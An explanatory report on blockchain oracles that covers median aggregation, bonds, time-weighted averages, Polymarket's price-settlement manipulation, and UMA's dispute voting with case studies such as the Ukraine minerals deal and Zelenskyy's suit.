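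A later report, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026), quotes the Foundation as saying that a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash was vulnerable to today's computers, but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Another later report, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), cites a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web connections and cryptocurrency wallets.

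These accounts may be compatible, because elliptic curve cryptography is a family of systems and a weakness may affect only some of them. No effect on oracle signatures has been made public. An oracle that signs the way an ordinary Ethereum wallet does would presumably be as safe as the wallet, but some oracles use other kinds of signature. A contract whose code cannot be changed may also have no way to accept a new signature scheme.

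### What a proof of origin establishes

If the cryptography is sound, the notary is honest and the enclave is intact, the proof establishes that a server with a valid certificate for a given web address sent specific data during a specific session. It does not establish that the data is correct, or that other visitors would see the same data. A website can show different pages to different visitors, for example by giving times in each visitor's own time zone. Many sites also publish text written by users, so a sentence proven to come from a newspaper's website might have come from a reader's comment rather than an article.

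Like an ordinary signature, these methods cannot detect a false entry at the source. Town Crier could have fetched the suspicious Paris temperature, and its signature would have been valid.

A proof also remains valid after the source corrects a mistake. If someone had made a proof of the war map while it showed the false advance at Myrnohrad, that proof would still pass every check.

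## Combining reports and limiting sudden changes

Because a proof of origin cannot show that a figure is wrong, many oracles combine reports from several feeders into one value. A contract can limit how much it relies on that value, for instance by averaging it over time or rejecting sudden jumps. These limits also inconvenience honest users, because a real crash can look much like an attack.

### Why oracles use the median

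Suppose seven feeders report the price of ether. Four are honest and report $1,998, $1,999, $2,001 and $2,002. The other three each report $1,000,000. The mean of the seven figures is about $429,714, but the median, the fourth figure in order, is $2,002.

If no more than three of seven reports are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. At least four reports are at or below the median, and at most three of those can be false, so at least one honest report is at or below it. By the same reasoning, at least one honest report is at or above it. A single false report can move the mean outside this range, because every $7 added to that report raises the mean by $1.

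Dishonest feeders can still move the median anywhere within the range of honest reports. In the example, they raised it from $2,000, the median of the four honest reports, to $2,002. Such a shift hardly matters in a calm market, but in a crash honest reports may differ by hundreds of dollars. With a fourth false report, the dishonest feeders could set the median at any price.

*SoK* reports that Synthetix, a trading platform, used the mean of prices from two feeders. An attacker inflated one price by a factor of 1,000, which would make the mean about 500 times too high, and Synthetix lost several million dollars.

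Taking the median also makes sense only if the feeders are measuring the same thing. Suppose three of six feeders report that a flight touched down 40 minutes late and the other three report that it reached the gate 50 minutes late. The usual median of an even number of reports is halfway between the middle two, so the oracle would report 45 minutes, a delay that no feeder observed. For answers that fall into separate groups, *SoK* recommends the mode, the most common answer. Here the two answers tie, so the contract's terms would have to specify whether the delay is measured at touchdown or at the gate.

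### Copied reports and sealed submissions

If seven feeders each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, four or more will be wrong about once in 5,000 rounds. If six of them copy the seventh, all seven will be wrong once in 20 rounds, even though the contract still receives seven signed reports.

Copying another feeder's report saves a feeder the cost of collecting the data and protects it from penalties for reporting an unusual figure. On many blockchains copying is also easy, because transactions are public while they wait for a place in a block. A feeder can read another's pending report and submit the same number, which researchers call a mirroring attack.

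Sealed submissions prevent feeders from copying each other's prices. Before a deadline, each feeder publishes one hash computed from its price, its address and a long random number. After the deadline, it reveals the price and the random number, and the contract recomputes the hash to check that they match. Without the random number, a rival could hash every plausible price until one matched. Because the hash includes the feeder's address, a rival that submits the same hash and later repeats the revealed price and number will fail the check.

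Sealing reports takes two rounds of messages, so it suits a daily price better than one that changes every second. A feeder might also refuse to reveal its figure after seeing the others, unless there is a penalty for refusing. Sealing doesn't prevent feeders from agreeing on a number in private or all consulting the same website.

Even separate markets may not be independent. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how Chainlink calculates the cryptocurrency prices that settle some Polymarket bets. Several data firms each compute a volume-weighted average price across many exchanges. Each node operator takes the median of the firms' figures, and the network publishes the median of the operators' results.

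One dishonest firm or operator would have little influence on the combined price. But arbitrageurs keep prices on different exchanges close together, so a large purchase on one exchange soon raises the price on the others. Bitcoin's price on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, was typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's combined price. A trader who moves Binance's price can therefore move the combined price too, even if every firm and operator reports correctly.

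### Choosing feeders and sizing their bonds

A central operator, a token vote or a bond requirement can determine who may report. *SoK* warns that a vote can be little different from central control if a few people hold most of the tokens or if voters get all their information from the project's leaders. Among the systems it surveyed in 2021, Chainlink ranked feeders by their bonds and past accuracy, while Band Protocol picked at random from the 100 participants with the most at stake. Random selection makes it harder to prepare a bribe if nobody can predict the choice.

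A bond discourages false reports only if the oracle can detect them. Some designs take part of a feeder's bond when its report is too far from the median. A wide tolerance lets moderately false reports go unpunished, while a narrow one penalises honest feeders that are slow or read a fast-moving market at a slightly different moment. The rule also penalises accurate feeders when most feeders are wrong.

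The basic condition for security is that the cost of corruption must exceed the gain. Let B be each feeder's bond, k the number of feeders an attacker must control, and G the total gain from a false report. If the attacker is certain to lose the bonds, the condition is

kB > G.

With seven feeders and a median, an attacker must control four, so k is 4. An attacker who runs four feeders would forfeit four bonds, and an attacker who bribes them would have to offer each feeder at least its bond plus any future fees it expects to lose. If the attacker keeps the gain G and the feeders forfeit their bonds, each worth B, only with probability p, the requirement rises to kB > G/p, as in the supply-chain scheme.

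Suppose each feeder posts a $1 million bond, so corrupting four costs $4 million. If a false price could extract $3 million from a lending contract, the attack would lose money. But if a second lender with the same exposure starts using the feed, the gain rises to $6 million and the attack becomes profitable. This can happen without an error by either lender, since each could compare the $4 million in bonds with its own $3 million exposure and conclude that it was safe.

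Large oracle networks serve many contracts at once. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that 162 platforms with about $5.5 billion in assets rely on the oracle network Pyth. No single false price could release all of that money, so the total overstates what an attacker could gain. The relevant figure is the amount that all contracts together would wrongly pay out on one false report, which is much harder to calculate.

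Because the gain can also come from side bets, *SoK* concludes that nobody can fully account for it. It says UMA is designed to adjust the required collateral to keep the cost of corruption above the projected profit, as defined by whoever requests the data.

Bonds also don't deter someone who moves the market that honest feeders read, because the feeders report the price correctly and keep their bonds. The cost of corruption is then the cost of moving the market, which may be far less than four bonds.

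### Averaging a price over time

One way to raise the cost of moving a market price is to use a time-weighted average price, or TWAP. If the price was p₁ for a time t₁, then p₂ for a time t₂ and so on, the average is

TWAP = (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ).

In the pool described earlier, a purchase with 500,000 USDC raised the price of ether from 2,000 to 3,125 USDC. If the price stands at 2,000 for 29 minutes and at 3,125 for one, the 30-minute average is

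(29 × 2,000 + 1 × 3,125) / 30 = 2,037.5.

The spot price is 56% too high, but the average is less than 2% too high. A price distorted only within a flash-loan transaction does not affect the average. To keep the price high for longer, the attacker has to leave money in the pool while arbitrageurs sell ether at the inflated price.

A TWAP is still a mean, so even a brief extreme price can distort it. One minute at 100 times the normal price would raise a 30-minute average to 4.3 times the normal price. The third version of Uniswap lets contracts use a geometric mean, which averages proportional changes. The same minute would then raise the result by only 17%. But the geometric mean is more sensitive to very low prices. One minute at a hundredth of the normal price would lower it by 14%, compared with 3% for the ordinary average.

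All such averages lag behind real changes. If ether's true value fell from $2,000 to $1,000 ten minutes ago, the 30-minute average is still

(20 × 2,000 + 10 × 1,000) / 30 ≈ 1,667.

A lender that requires collateral worth 150% of a loan would then lend $1,111 against ether worth $1,000. A borrower could abandon the deposit and keep the extra $111 without manipulating anything. The contract would also be slow to liquidate older loans whose collateral no longer covered them.

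A shorter window reduces this lag but makes the average easier to manipulate. The lender could instead value new collateral at the lower of the average and the current price, which would limit this loan to $667. But then anyone who could briefly push the price down could stop honest customers from borrowing.

### Polymarket's switch to averages

According to Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026), the platform used single price snapshots to settle short "up or down" bets on cryptocurrency prices until 7 August 2026, when it began comparing two averages instead. At first, each average covered the previous 30 seconds in five-minute markets and the previous 60 seconds in 15-minute and four-hour markets. On 14 August, the five-minute markets also moved to 60 seconds.

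The change came after evidence of manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin market, which had opened on 12 February. A trader could bet that bitcoin would finish higher, then buy enough bitcoin just before settlement to raise the price and win the bet. Dai and colleagues found that net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds before settlement rose by about half after the launch. The price moves partly reversed within another ten seconds, which would be unusual if the traders had been acting on real news about bitcoin's value.

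The researchers then classified a five-minute period as manipulated if its trading at the end was among the most unusual 10%. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, that side lost 34% of the time in manipulated periods where the late trading went against it, compared with 1% of the time in ordinary periods. Over about two months, 821 accounts they identified as likely manipulators made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

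Hedging would be an innocent reason for this trading, but it seems unlikely. A firm that has sold many "up" bets might buy bitcoin to protect itself, which would also push up the price. But when one side is almost certain to win, a small move in bitcoin barely changes the bet's value, so there is little to hedge. Dai and colleagues also point out that firms would normally hedge gradually as they sold the bets, whereas this trading came in a burst at the end. However, they cannot observe the traders' intentions and identified the likely manipulators by their profits.

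Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June, Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the change on 30 July. With a 60-second average, pushing the price during the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as much.

To test the effect, Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before 7 August with the 79 days from 14 August. In the first 79 days, they identified 921 accounts as likely manipulators, which together made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In the second 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000 in periods with equally unusual trading.

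That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers selected the 921 accounts for their profits in the first period, so some decline was likely even without a new rule. Only 323 of them traded in the second period, and some owners may have opened new accounts.

The bet results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on which accounts the researchers chose. Before the change, sides with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 27% of the time when a large late push went against them. Afterwards they lost 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% in ordinary periods. The researchers measured the chances ten seconds before the close in the first period and 60 seconds before it in the second, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. They also found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full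 minute.

Longer bets may also help. Even before the change, the increase in late trading was only about 7% in the 15-minute market. Over 15 minutes, the price has more time to move well away from the line, so a late push is less likely to change the result.

The delay in an average matters much less for a bet than for a loan. A lender needs to know what collateral is worth now, but the terms of a bet can define the outcome as a comparison of two averages. Bettors then know in advance that they are betting on the averages.

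The new averaging windows in Polymarket's notice apply only to five-minute, 15-minute and four-hour bitcoin markets. According to Dai and colleagues, the hourly and daily contracts use the price on a single exchange directly.

### Limits on jumps, loans and trading

A contract can also restrict what it does when a price looks suspicious. Each of the usual restrictions would sometimes block legitimate activity.

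| Safeguard | Honest event it would wrongly block |
|---|---|
| Reject prices that jump too far | A real crash or surge |
| Require two oracles to agree | A fast market in which one oracle updates before the other |
| Cap total borrowing against a token | A large loan against sound collateral, or rising demand for a newly popular token |
| Pause automatically after an alarm | Borrowers repaying or adding collateral during a real crash |

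The contracts of Twindex, a DeFi platform, did not limit sudden price changes. Xiong and colleagues write that the contracts could accept prices more than 50% outside the normal range, and Twindex lost about $3.8 million in February 2022.

But suppose a contract rejects any price more than 10% away from the last one it accepted, and ether really falls from $2,000 to $1,000 between two reports. The contract rejects the new price and keeps using $2,000. If ether stays near $1,000, the contract will reject every correct report until somebody intervenes. Until then, it would lend $1,333 against ether worth $1,000, a larger error than the 30-minute average would have caused after ten minutes.

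The contract could instead let its price move by up to 10% with each report, so it would take seven reports to reach $1,000. It would reach a false price just as quickly as a true one if the false reports continued, so the limit only gives people time to notice.

Delayed prices can also cause damage when they catch up. In March 2020, heavy traffic on Ethereum prevented feeders from updating prices for MakerDAO, a lending platform, so its reported price was out of date even though the feeders had not lied. According to *SoK*, the reported price then jumped and set off mass liquidations, and the platform failed to auction the collateral adequately.

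Comparing two oracles could have stopped the loan from Nostra, but it would not help if both oracles took their prices from the same thinly traded market. It also lets anyone who can corrupt one oracle stop the contract from working. That is less serious than a theft, but it could hurt borrowers who need to act quickly, and someone might profit from the interruption.

A borrowing cap limits losses even if every price check fails. If Nostra had allowed at most $100,000 of borrowing against NSTR, it could have lost at most $100,000 instead of about $3.5 million. The cap has to apply to the money borrowed, because a limit on the number of tokens deposited would not have protected Bonzo Lend, where the attacker deposited only 250 SAUCE.

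Caps also help meet the condition for security by reducing the gain from manipulation. If each of the two lenders in the earlier example limited its possible loss to $1.5 million, the total gain would fall from $6 million to $3 million, and the feeders' $4 million in bonds would again be enough. However, the platforms would have to turn away some honest borrowers.

An automatic pause has to take effect before the money leaves, and at Bonzo the money left within seconds. A contract can check the price inside the transaction that requests the loan, so that the transaction fails if the price looks wrong.

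A pause that blocks new loans and withdrawals but still allows repayments and extra deposits would protect the lenders' money without trapping most borrowers. It is harder to decide whether to pause liquidations. Stopping them increases the lenders' losses if the price has really crashed, but allowing them takes sound collateral from borrowers if the low price is false.

### Testing an average with an automatic pause

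Xiong and colleagues propose combining several of these defences. Their design processes price data inside an enclave like Town Crier's and gives more weight to feeders with good records. The contract averages prices over several blocks and suspends critical functions if the current price differs too much from the average. The design also changes the computers' network settings so that feeders can send prices faster.

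A small computer simulation tested the average and the pause. A pool held 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, which put the price at 2,000 USDC per ETH. An attacker then sold 50 ETH to the pool. By the constant-product formula, this left the pool with 150 ETH and about 133,333 USDC, so the price fell to 888.89 USDC. An oracle that reported the spot price was therefore wrong by 55.56%. The reported average stayed within 5% of the original price, and its gap from the spot price exceeded a 10% threshold, which triggered the pause.

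The result is correct, but it mostly follows from the formula for an average. If the false price occupies a fraction f of the averaging window, the error in the average is 55.56% × f. This error is below 5% whenever f is less than 9%, or about 2.7 minutes of a 30-minute window. Xiong and colleagues don't state the length of their window or how long the false price lasted, so the 5% figure is of little use for predicting how the defence would perform elsewhere. The attacker moved the pool's price just as far in both cases, and only the oracle's response differed.

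The test also left out the cases in which these defences are most likely to fail. It covered one trade in one pool, and did not include a longer attempt to keep the price low or a genuine crash. If ether had really lost 55.56% of its value, the pool would have shown the same spot price and the contract would still have paused, but the average would have been wrong. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the defence raises the cost of an attack, but they did not calculate that cost. The simulation also did not test the enclave or the weighting of feeders.

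They separately built a program that searches for contracts with missing safeguards, such as those that use a spot price without averaging it or checking it against another source. They tested it on 52 contracts with price-manipulation flaws and 108 that had passed security audits. The reported rates imply that it caught 48 of the 52 and wrongly flagged five of the 108. It could be useful as a first check before a contract goes live. But about a third of the test contracts were flawed. If only one contract in 100 had such a flaw, the same error rates would produce about five false alarms for every flaw it caught.

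## Settling disputed outcomes by bonds and votes

Medians and averages only work on numbers. No data feed reports whether two governments have reached an agreement, so somebody has to read the news and the contract's terms and decide. An optimistic oracle leaves this to volunteers who post a bond. It accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it before a deadline, and only a dispute leads to a vote.

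### From proposal to payout

Suppose a smart contract pays out if a city and its bus drivers' union reach a wage agreement by 30 June. UMA, the oracle that settles most Polymarket questions, would handle it in these steps.

1. The contract posts the question, with instructions for answering it, a reward for the proposer, the size of the bond and a waiting period.
2. A proposer answers "yes" and posts the bond.
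3. During the waiting period, anyone can check the answer. If nobody objects, the contract accepts "yes", and the proposer gets the bond back with the reward.
4. Someone who believes there is no agreement can challenge the answer by posting a bond of their own.
5. Holders of UMA's token vote. They submit sealed votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.
6. The losing side forfeits its bond, part of which goes to the winner, and the contract pays according to the vote.

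On Polymarket, the first challenge also makes the contract drop the proposed answer and request a new one. The market waits for the vote only if someone challenges a later answer. In Nechepurenko's records, which run to November 2025, there were 1,477 of these replacement requests, and users challenged the answers to 253 of them (17%), so most disputed markets didn't have to wait for the vote. For those that did, the median time from the later challenge to settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the version of Polymarket's contract.

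Many challenges concern timing. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by result. In 54%, voters decided that the proposer had answered too early. They chose "yes" in 25% and "no" in 19%, and found the answer unknown in 2%.

### When nobody challenges a false answer

The waiting period protects a contract only if somebody checks the answer and thinks a challenge is worth the risk. Let b be the challenger's bond, r the reward for a successful challenge, c the cost of checking and p the probability that the voters will agree with the challenger. A challenge pays on average if

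pr − (1 − p)b − c > 0, or p > (b + c)/(b + r).

According to Polymarket Guide's *Understanding the Dispute Process*, a challenger risks $750 to win $250. To expect a profit, the challenger must be more than 75% sure of winning, even if checking the outcome costs nothing. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) analyses a version in which the winner takes the loser's whole bond. If the two bonds are equal and checking costs little, the challenger needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure.

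A bigger obstacle is that people have to pay to check an answer before they know whether it is false. If one proposal in 100 is false, someone who checks them all earns $250 per 100 checks, or $2.50 each. Liu and colleagues estimate that 20 minutes of a person's time costs about $4, so careful checking would lose money. Checkers earn even less as proposers become more honest.

Bettors who stand to lose money from a false answer have their own reason to challenge it. Someone who would lose $5,000 will probably risk a $750 bond to stop it. But if 500 people would each lose $10, each may prefer to leave the bond to someone else. Programs can watch for new proposals and challenge them automatically, which helps more with sports scores than with wage agreements. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that small or obscure questions remain exposed until someone pays for watchers.

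Proposers have a strong incentive to be careful if someone is checking their proposals. The reward for an unchallenged proposal was $5 in August 2025, and Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* put it at $2 by May 2026. A proposer who risks a $750 bond to earn $2 must avoid losing a dispute 99.7% of the time to break even. A Polymarket help page, *How are prediction markets resolved*, warns that anyone who proposes too early loses the whole bond.

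### Why voters might tell the truth

The contract has no correct answer to check the votes against, so it needs another way to reward good voters. In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed rewarding voters who agree with each other. He based the idea on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling.

Buterin imagines two prisoners in separate rooms who will go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Seven of the numbers look random and one is 100,000. Most people would pick 100,000 because they expect the other prisoner to notice it too. Such an answer is called a Schelling point, and Buterin argues that the truth is usually the most powerful one. Police rely on this when they question suspects separately, since truthful suspects will give matching accounts without planning to, while liars have to agree on a story in advance.

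In SchellingCoin, participants submit sealed reports of a figure, such as the price of ether. They then reveal their reports, and everyone whose report falls in the middle half earns a reward. The system depends on each participant expecting the others to be honest.

Buterin recognised that this expectation can fail. Anyone with more than half of the votes can choose the result. Someone with 49% could announce a false answer in advance, and others might vote for it for fear of ending up in the minority. Buterin thought a coalition with 49% could probably break the system, one with 1% could not, and only experience would show where the limit lies.

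### Augur, Kleros and UMA

Three well-known systems use versions of this idea. Augur is a prediction market with its own oracle, Kleros is an arbitration service, and UMA answers questions for other platforms.

| | Augur | Kleros | UMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Token holders who back an answer with their tokens | A random panel of people who have staked tokens | Everyone who has staked tokens, in proportion to their stake |
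| What a losing voter risks | All the tokens placed on the losing answer | Part of the stake | 0.1% of the stake per vote, under the rules at launch |
| How a dispute escalates | Each side has to add larger stakes, and Augur may finally split | Each appeal goes to a larger panel | Voters try again if too few agree |

In Augur's design, a designated reporter answers first, and others can dispute the answer by staking tokens on a different one. A dispute succeeds only if the new answer ends up with twice as many tokens as all the others combined. If $100 worth of tokens backs "no", its opponents need $200 for "yes" to take the lead. The "no" side then has to add $300, for a total of $400, to regain it, and "yes" has to add another $600 to respond. The winners take most of what the losers staked, so a wealthy person who backs a false answer attracts opponents who hope to win those tokens.

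If the bond in a dispute reaches about 2.5% of all Augur's tokens, the system splits into one copy for each possible answer, and holders move their tokens irreversibly into one of them. A group that controls most of the tokens can still declare a falsehood true in its own copy, but its tokens may be worth little if traders prefer the copy with the true answer.

Kleros draws jurors at random, and a larger stake gives a greater chance of selection. Jurors who vote against the final majority lose tokens to those who voted with it. A typical first panel has three seats, and each appeal doubles the panel and adds one. If a dishonest group holds 30% of the stake, it has a 22% chance of a majority on a panel of three, 13% on a panel of seven, 5% on 15 and 1% on 31. Larger panels increase the group's chance if it holds most of the stake. With 60%, its chance rises from 65% on a panel of three to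 87% on 31.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that in Kleros appeals, the loser's deposit reimburses the winner's fees. This discourages appeals made only to cause delay, but someone with a good case still has to raise the deposit.

UMA puts a disputed question to all its stakers at once. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, stakers must vote with at least 5 million tokens, and 65% of all staked tokens must support the same answer. If the vote misses either threshold, the question moves to the next round, and voters can delete a question that has failed four times. Stakers who miss a vote pay the same penalty as those who lose one, and the penalties go to those who voted with the majority. A losing party cannot appeal to a different panel.

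### Voters who profit from the wrong answer

Voters may also bet on the outcome they are deciding. Suppose a voter has $1 million staked in UMA and spends $20,000 on claims in a false answer at 5 cents each. If that answer wins, the 400,000 claims pay $400,000, and the honest voters pay the penalty for being in the minority. If it loses, the voter forfeits $1,000 of the stake and the $20,000. Under the earlier deterrence model, the bond is far too small for the possible gain.

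UMA replies that the main deterrent is the fall in the value of the attackers' own tokens, not the penalty. A dishonest majority would need 65% of the staked tokens, and stakers have to wait a week to withdraw. UMA expects its token to lose much of its value in that week if the oracle has given a false answer. Attackers who held $50 million worth would lose $10 million if the price fell by a fifth.

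This deterrent works best when the attackers own most of the tokens and everyone can see that they lied. A holder with a tenth of the tokens may be able to sway a close vote, but would bear only a tenth of the loss if the tokens fell in value. The price may hardly move if the public can't agree on whether the result was wrong. Liu and colleagues add that the loss does not depend on how much an attacker can gain from a particular market and does not compensate the bettors.

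They also estimated what manipulation could earn in 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions, using the value of outstanding claims. In 24 cases, this estimate exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. An attacker is unlikely to hold every claim on the losing side, so the true gain would often be smaller. But the comparison also assumes that attackers would lose all their tokens, and under UMA's rules they wouldn't.

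A few holders have most of UMA's votes. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, a 2025 survey, reports that the five largest wallets had 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 had more than the 65% needed to decide a question. In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) reported in June that nine holders controlled half the voting power. These figures may understate the concentration, since one person can use several wallets. Holders of more than 35% of the stake can block an answer by refusing to support it, so the five largest wallets could have blocked any result by acting together.

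UMA's sealed votes make copying harder, but a large token holder can still announce a position beforehand. Voters who fear the penalty for voting against the majority may then follow that holder instead of the evidence.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) presents an objection, credited to Andrew Miller, that someone could promise to pay voters for supporting a false answer, but only if that answer loses. A voter who believes the promise does at least as well by supporting the false answer, whatever the others do. If enough voters reason this way, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing.

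The argument applies even if every voter initially expects the truth to win, but it assumes that voters believe the promise, care only about money and disregard the system's future. The briber also needs enough money to make the promise credible, and would have to pay if the attempt failed.

One of several defences Buterin considered would let each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, so that an attacker had to corrupt all the later rounds too. He found this fragile because voters who expected a bribe to succeed in a future round would have a reason to go along with it now. He also considered having honest voters deliberately split their votes to collect both the reward and the bribe, but each of them would gain by defecting.

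He was more hopeful about Paul Sztorc's idea of requiring large deposits and putting more of each deposit at risk when the vote is close. The bribe would then have to exceed the deposit, so only a very wealthy attacker could credibly promise to pay it. UMA's 0.1% penalty puts far less at risk, so its defence rests mainly on the token's price.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests that even the basic voting game may partly resist such bribes. Buterin also pointed out that Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough participants are not purely selfish. But in a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) observed that once an attacker is large enough to succeed, the attack costs nothing, and others have a reason to join in.

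### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April, with about $7 million traded. A proposer answered "yes" before any qualifying agreement existed, according to Liu and colleagues. Somebody challenged the answer, but UMA's voters accepted it, and the market paid the "yes" side. The two countries signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, a month after the market's deadline.

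Press reports at the time attributed about 5 million tokens, or a quarter of the votes, to a single holder who used three accounts. Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented governance attack. A quarter of the votes is not enough to win under UMA's rules, so others must have voted the same way. They may have shared the holder's interest, followed a large voter to avoid the penalty, or believed that the answer was "yes".

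The last explanation has some basis. In late February, news organisations reported that Ukraine had agreed to the terms of a deal, but the signing fell through after the two presidents quarrelled at the White House. A voter could have argued that "agree" did not mean "sign". Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a clear error, because public evidence showed that no agreement met the market's terms. Polymarket described an attack, which also implies that the voters were at fault rather than the question.

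If so, every stage before the vote worked. The evidence was public and somebody paid to challenge the false answer. UMA had no stage after the vote at which anyone could correct the result.

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

Polymarket traders also bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that trading exceeded $200 million.

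Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in June in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some bettors called it a suit, while others objected that the pieces did not match or that he had no tie. Proposers submitted both "yes" and "no", users challenged both answers, and the final result was "no".

Traders accused UMA's large holders of deciding the result for their own benefit. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied any manipulation. The result doesn't show whether there was manipulation, because people who honestly thought the outfit was not a suit would have voted the same way as people who had bet on "no". Evidence that the large voters held "no" claims would show a conflict of interest, but not that their reading was wrong.

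### Dishonest votes and unclear questions

These two disputes need different remedies. If an informed and honest person could have worked out the answer, as Liu and colleagues believe was true of the minerals deal, larger penalties or a better appeal process might have helped. But if informed and honest people would still disagree, as they did about the suit, a penalty only punishes those who read the question differently from the majority, which gives voters a reason to consider how the largest holders will read it.

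Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer above UMA-style voting, though they say their design does not cover ambiguous questions. Anyone could post a bond and ask for a review, and voters' stakes would stay locked after the payout so that the reviewer could take them if the vote was false. The system would also pay voters for checking the evidence. In a simulation based on past disputes, rewards of up to about $120 were enough for 99% of the markets with sufficient stake, assuming that each check cost a voter $1 on average. At $4 a check, the maximum was $480, still less than one $750 bond. This design would allow the minerals dispute to be reviewed, but bettors would again have to trust one party.

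Besides vague nouns, a market's conditions, deadline or format can cause ambiguity. Dina describes a dispute in June 2026 over a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the market's terms required a "permanent" end to hostilities. In another case, the company Strategy sold bitcoin before a market's deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, so bettors disagreed about which date mattered. According to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship had two declared winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's format allowed only one.

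Better drafting would have prevented some of these disputes. The chess market could have included rules for a shared title, and the bitcoin market could have specified whether the date of sale or of disclosure counted. Liu and colleagues recommend settling such details before anyone bets. But Buterin noted in 2014 that a precise definition transfers power to whoever writes it. It may also pick out something bettors don't care about. A market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a matching jacket and trousers with a tie would be a different bet, though easier to settle.

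Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict disputes from a market's rules. Half of the 1,098 test questions had led to a dispute, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They infer that wording matters less than what happens later, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. But the models may have missed ambiguities in the rules. An ambiguity may also cause no dispute until an event exposes it. For example, the definition of a suit would not have mattered if Zelenskyy had worn military-style clothes until July.

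UMA also lets voters answer "unknown", in which case each side receives half the payout. This seems fair when neither reading is better, but it means that someone who buys an unlikely claim for 5 cents can collect 50 cents by persuading voters that the question has no clear answer.

### Proposals and disputes in late 2026

*Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket trades up to September 2026, describes the same basic sequence of proposal, challenge and token vote. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that users had challenged two "yes" answers to a question about the bitcoin wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. Under the rules, the outcome depends on which wallets the analytics firm Arkham identifies as Nakamoto's.

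The main change, in a new version of UMA's oracle, lets the platform that asks a question restrict proposals to a list of approved addresses. OpenZeppelin published an audit of this version in August 2025. The restriction could reduce careless early answers, the most common subject of disputes. Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose an answer. Nechepurenko found two updates to the default list but could not establish which past questions had enforced it, so it is unclear how open the system has been in practice.

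A few proposers make most of the proposals. On Polymarket's newest contract, one address made 66% of them in September 2025 and 45% in November. A wider group makes challenges, with 39 addresses making 64 in November. Anyone who relies on the waiting period depends more on the challengers than on the proposers, because a dominant proposer's error can affect many markets, but one attentive challenger is enough to stop a wrong proposal in each.

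Published estimates of the dispute rate range from 0.2% to 1.5%. UMA says that 99.8% of requests settle without a dispute. Wen and colleagues found that 558 of 140,582 Polymarket questions (0.4%) were disputed, and Nechepurenko reported disputes on 1% of proposals. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.5%.

The rates differ partly because Wen and colleagues' total included markets that were still open. The rate also varies with the version of Polymarket's contract. In Nechepurenko's data, users challenged 2.6% of first proposals on an older version but only 0.26% on the newest, which uses UMA's new oracle. That fits UMA's figure and might mean that approved proposers make fewer mistakes. But the rate had already fallen to 0.8% on the version in between, and the mix of questions may have changed too.

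Disputes are also concentrated in a few subjects. Wen and colleagues found that sports accounted for 31.5% of disputed questions, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%. Trading in the disputed questions totaled about $972 million, so even with a low dispute rate, large sums can depend on how voters decide. A list of approved proposers wouldn't change who votes or how voters interpret a word such as "permanent".

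## What can be done after a wrong payout

After UMA's voters accepted a false answer about the Ukraine minerals deal, the market paid the wrong bettors, and the contract had no way to take the money back. Any remedy must come from people with power over the contract, the tokens or the recipient. If such people exist, the contract still depends partly on trusted parties.

### Pausing the contract or rewriting the ledger

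Many smart contracts have a pause function that only the holders of certain keys can use. The developers may hold the keys or share them among a committee, such as one where four of seven members must sign. A pause protects money still in the contract but can't recall money that has left. Bonzo Lend's pause came too late to stop the main theft, though a faster one might have stopped a second account from borrowing at the false price.

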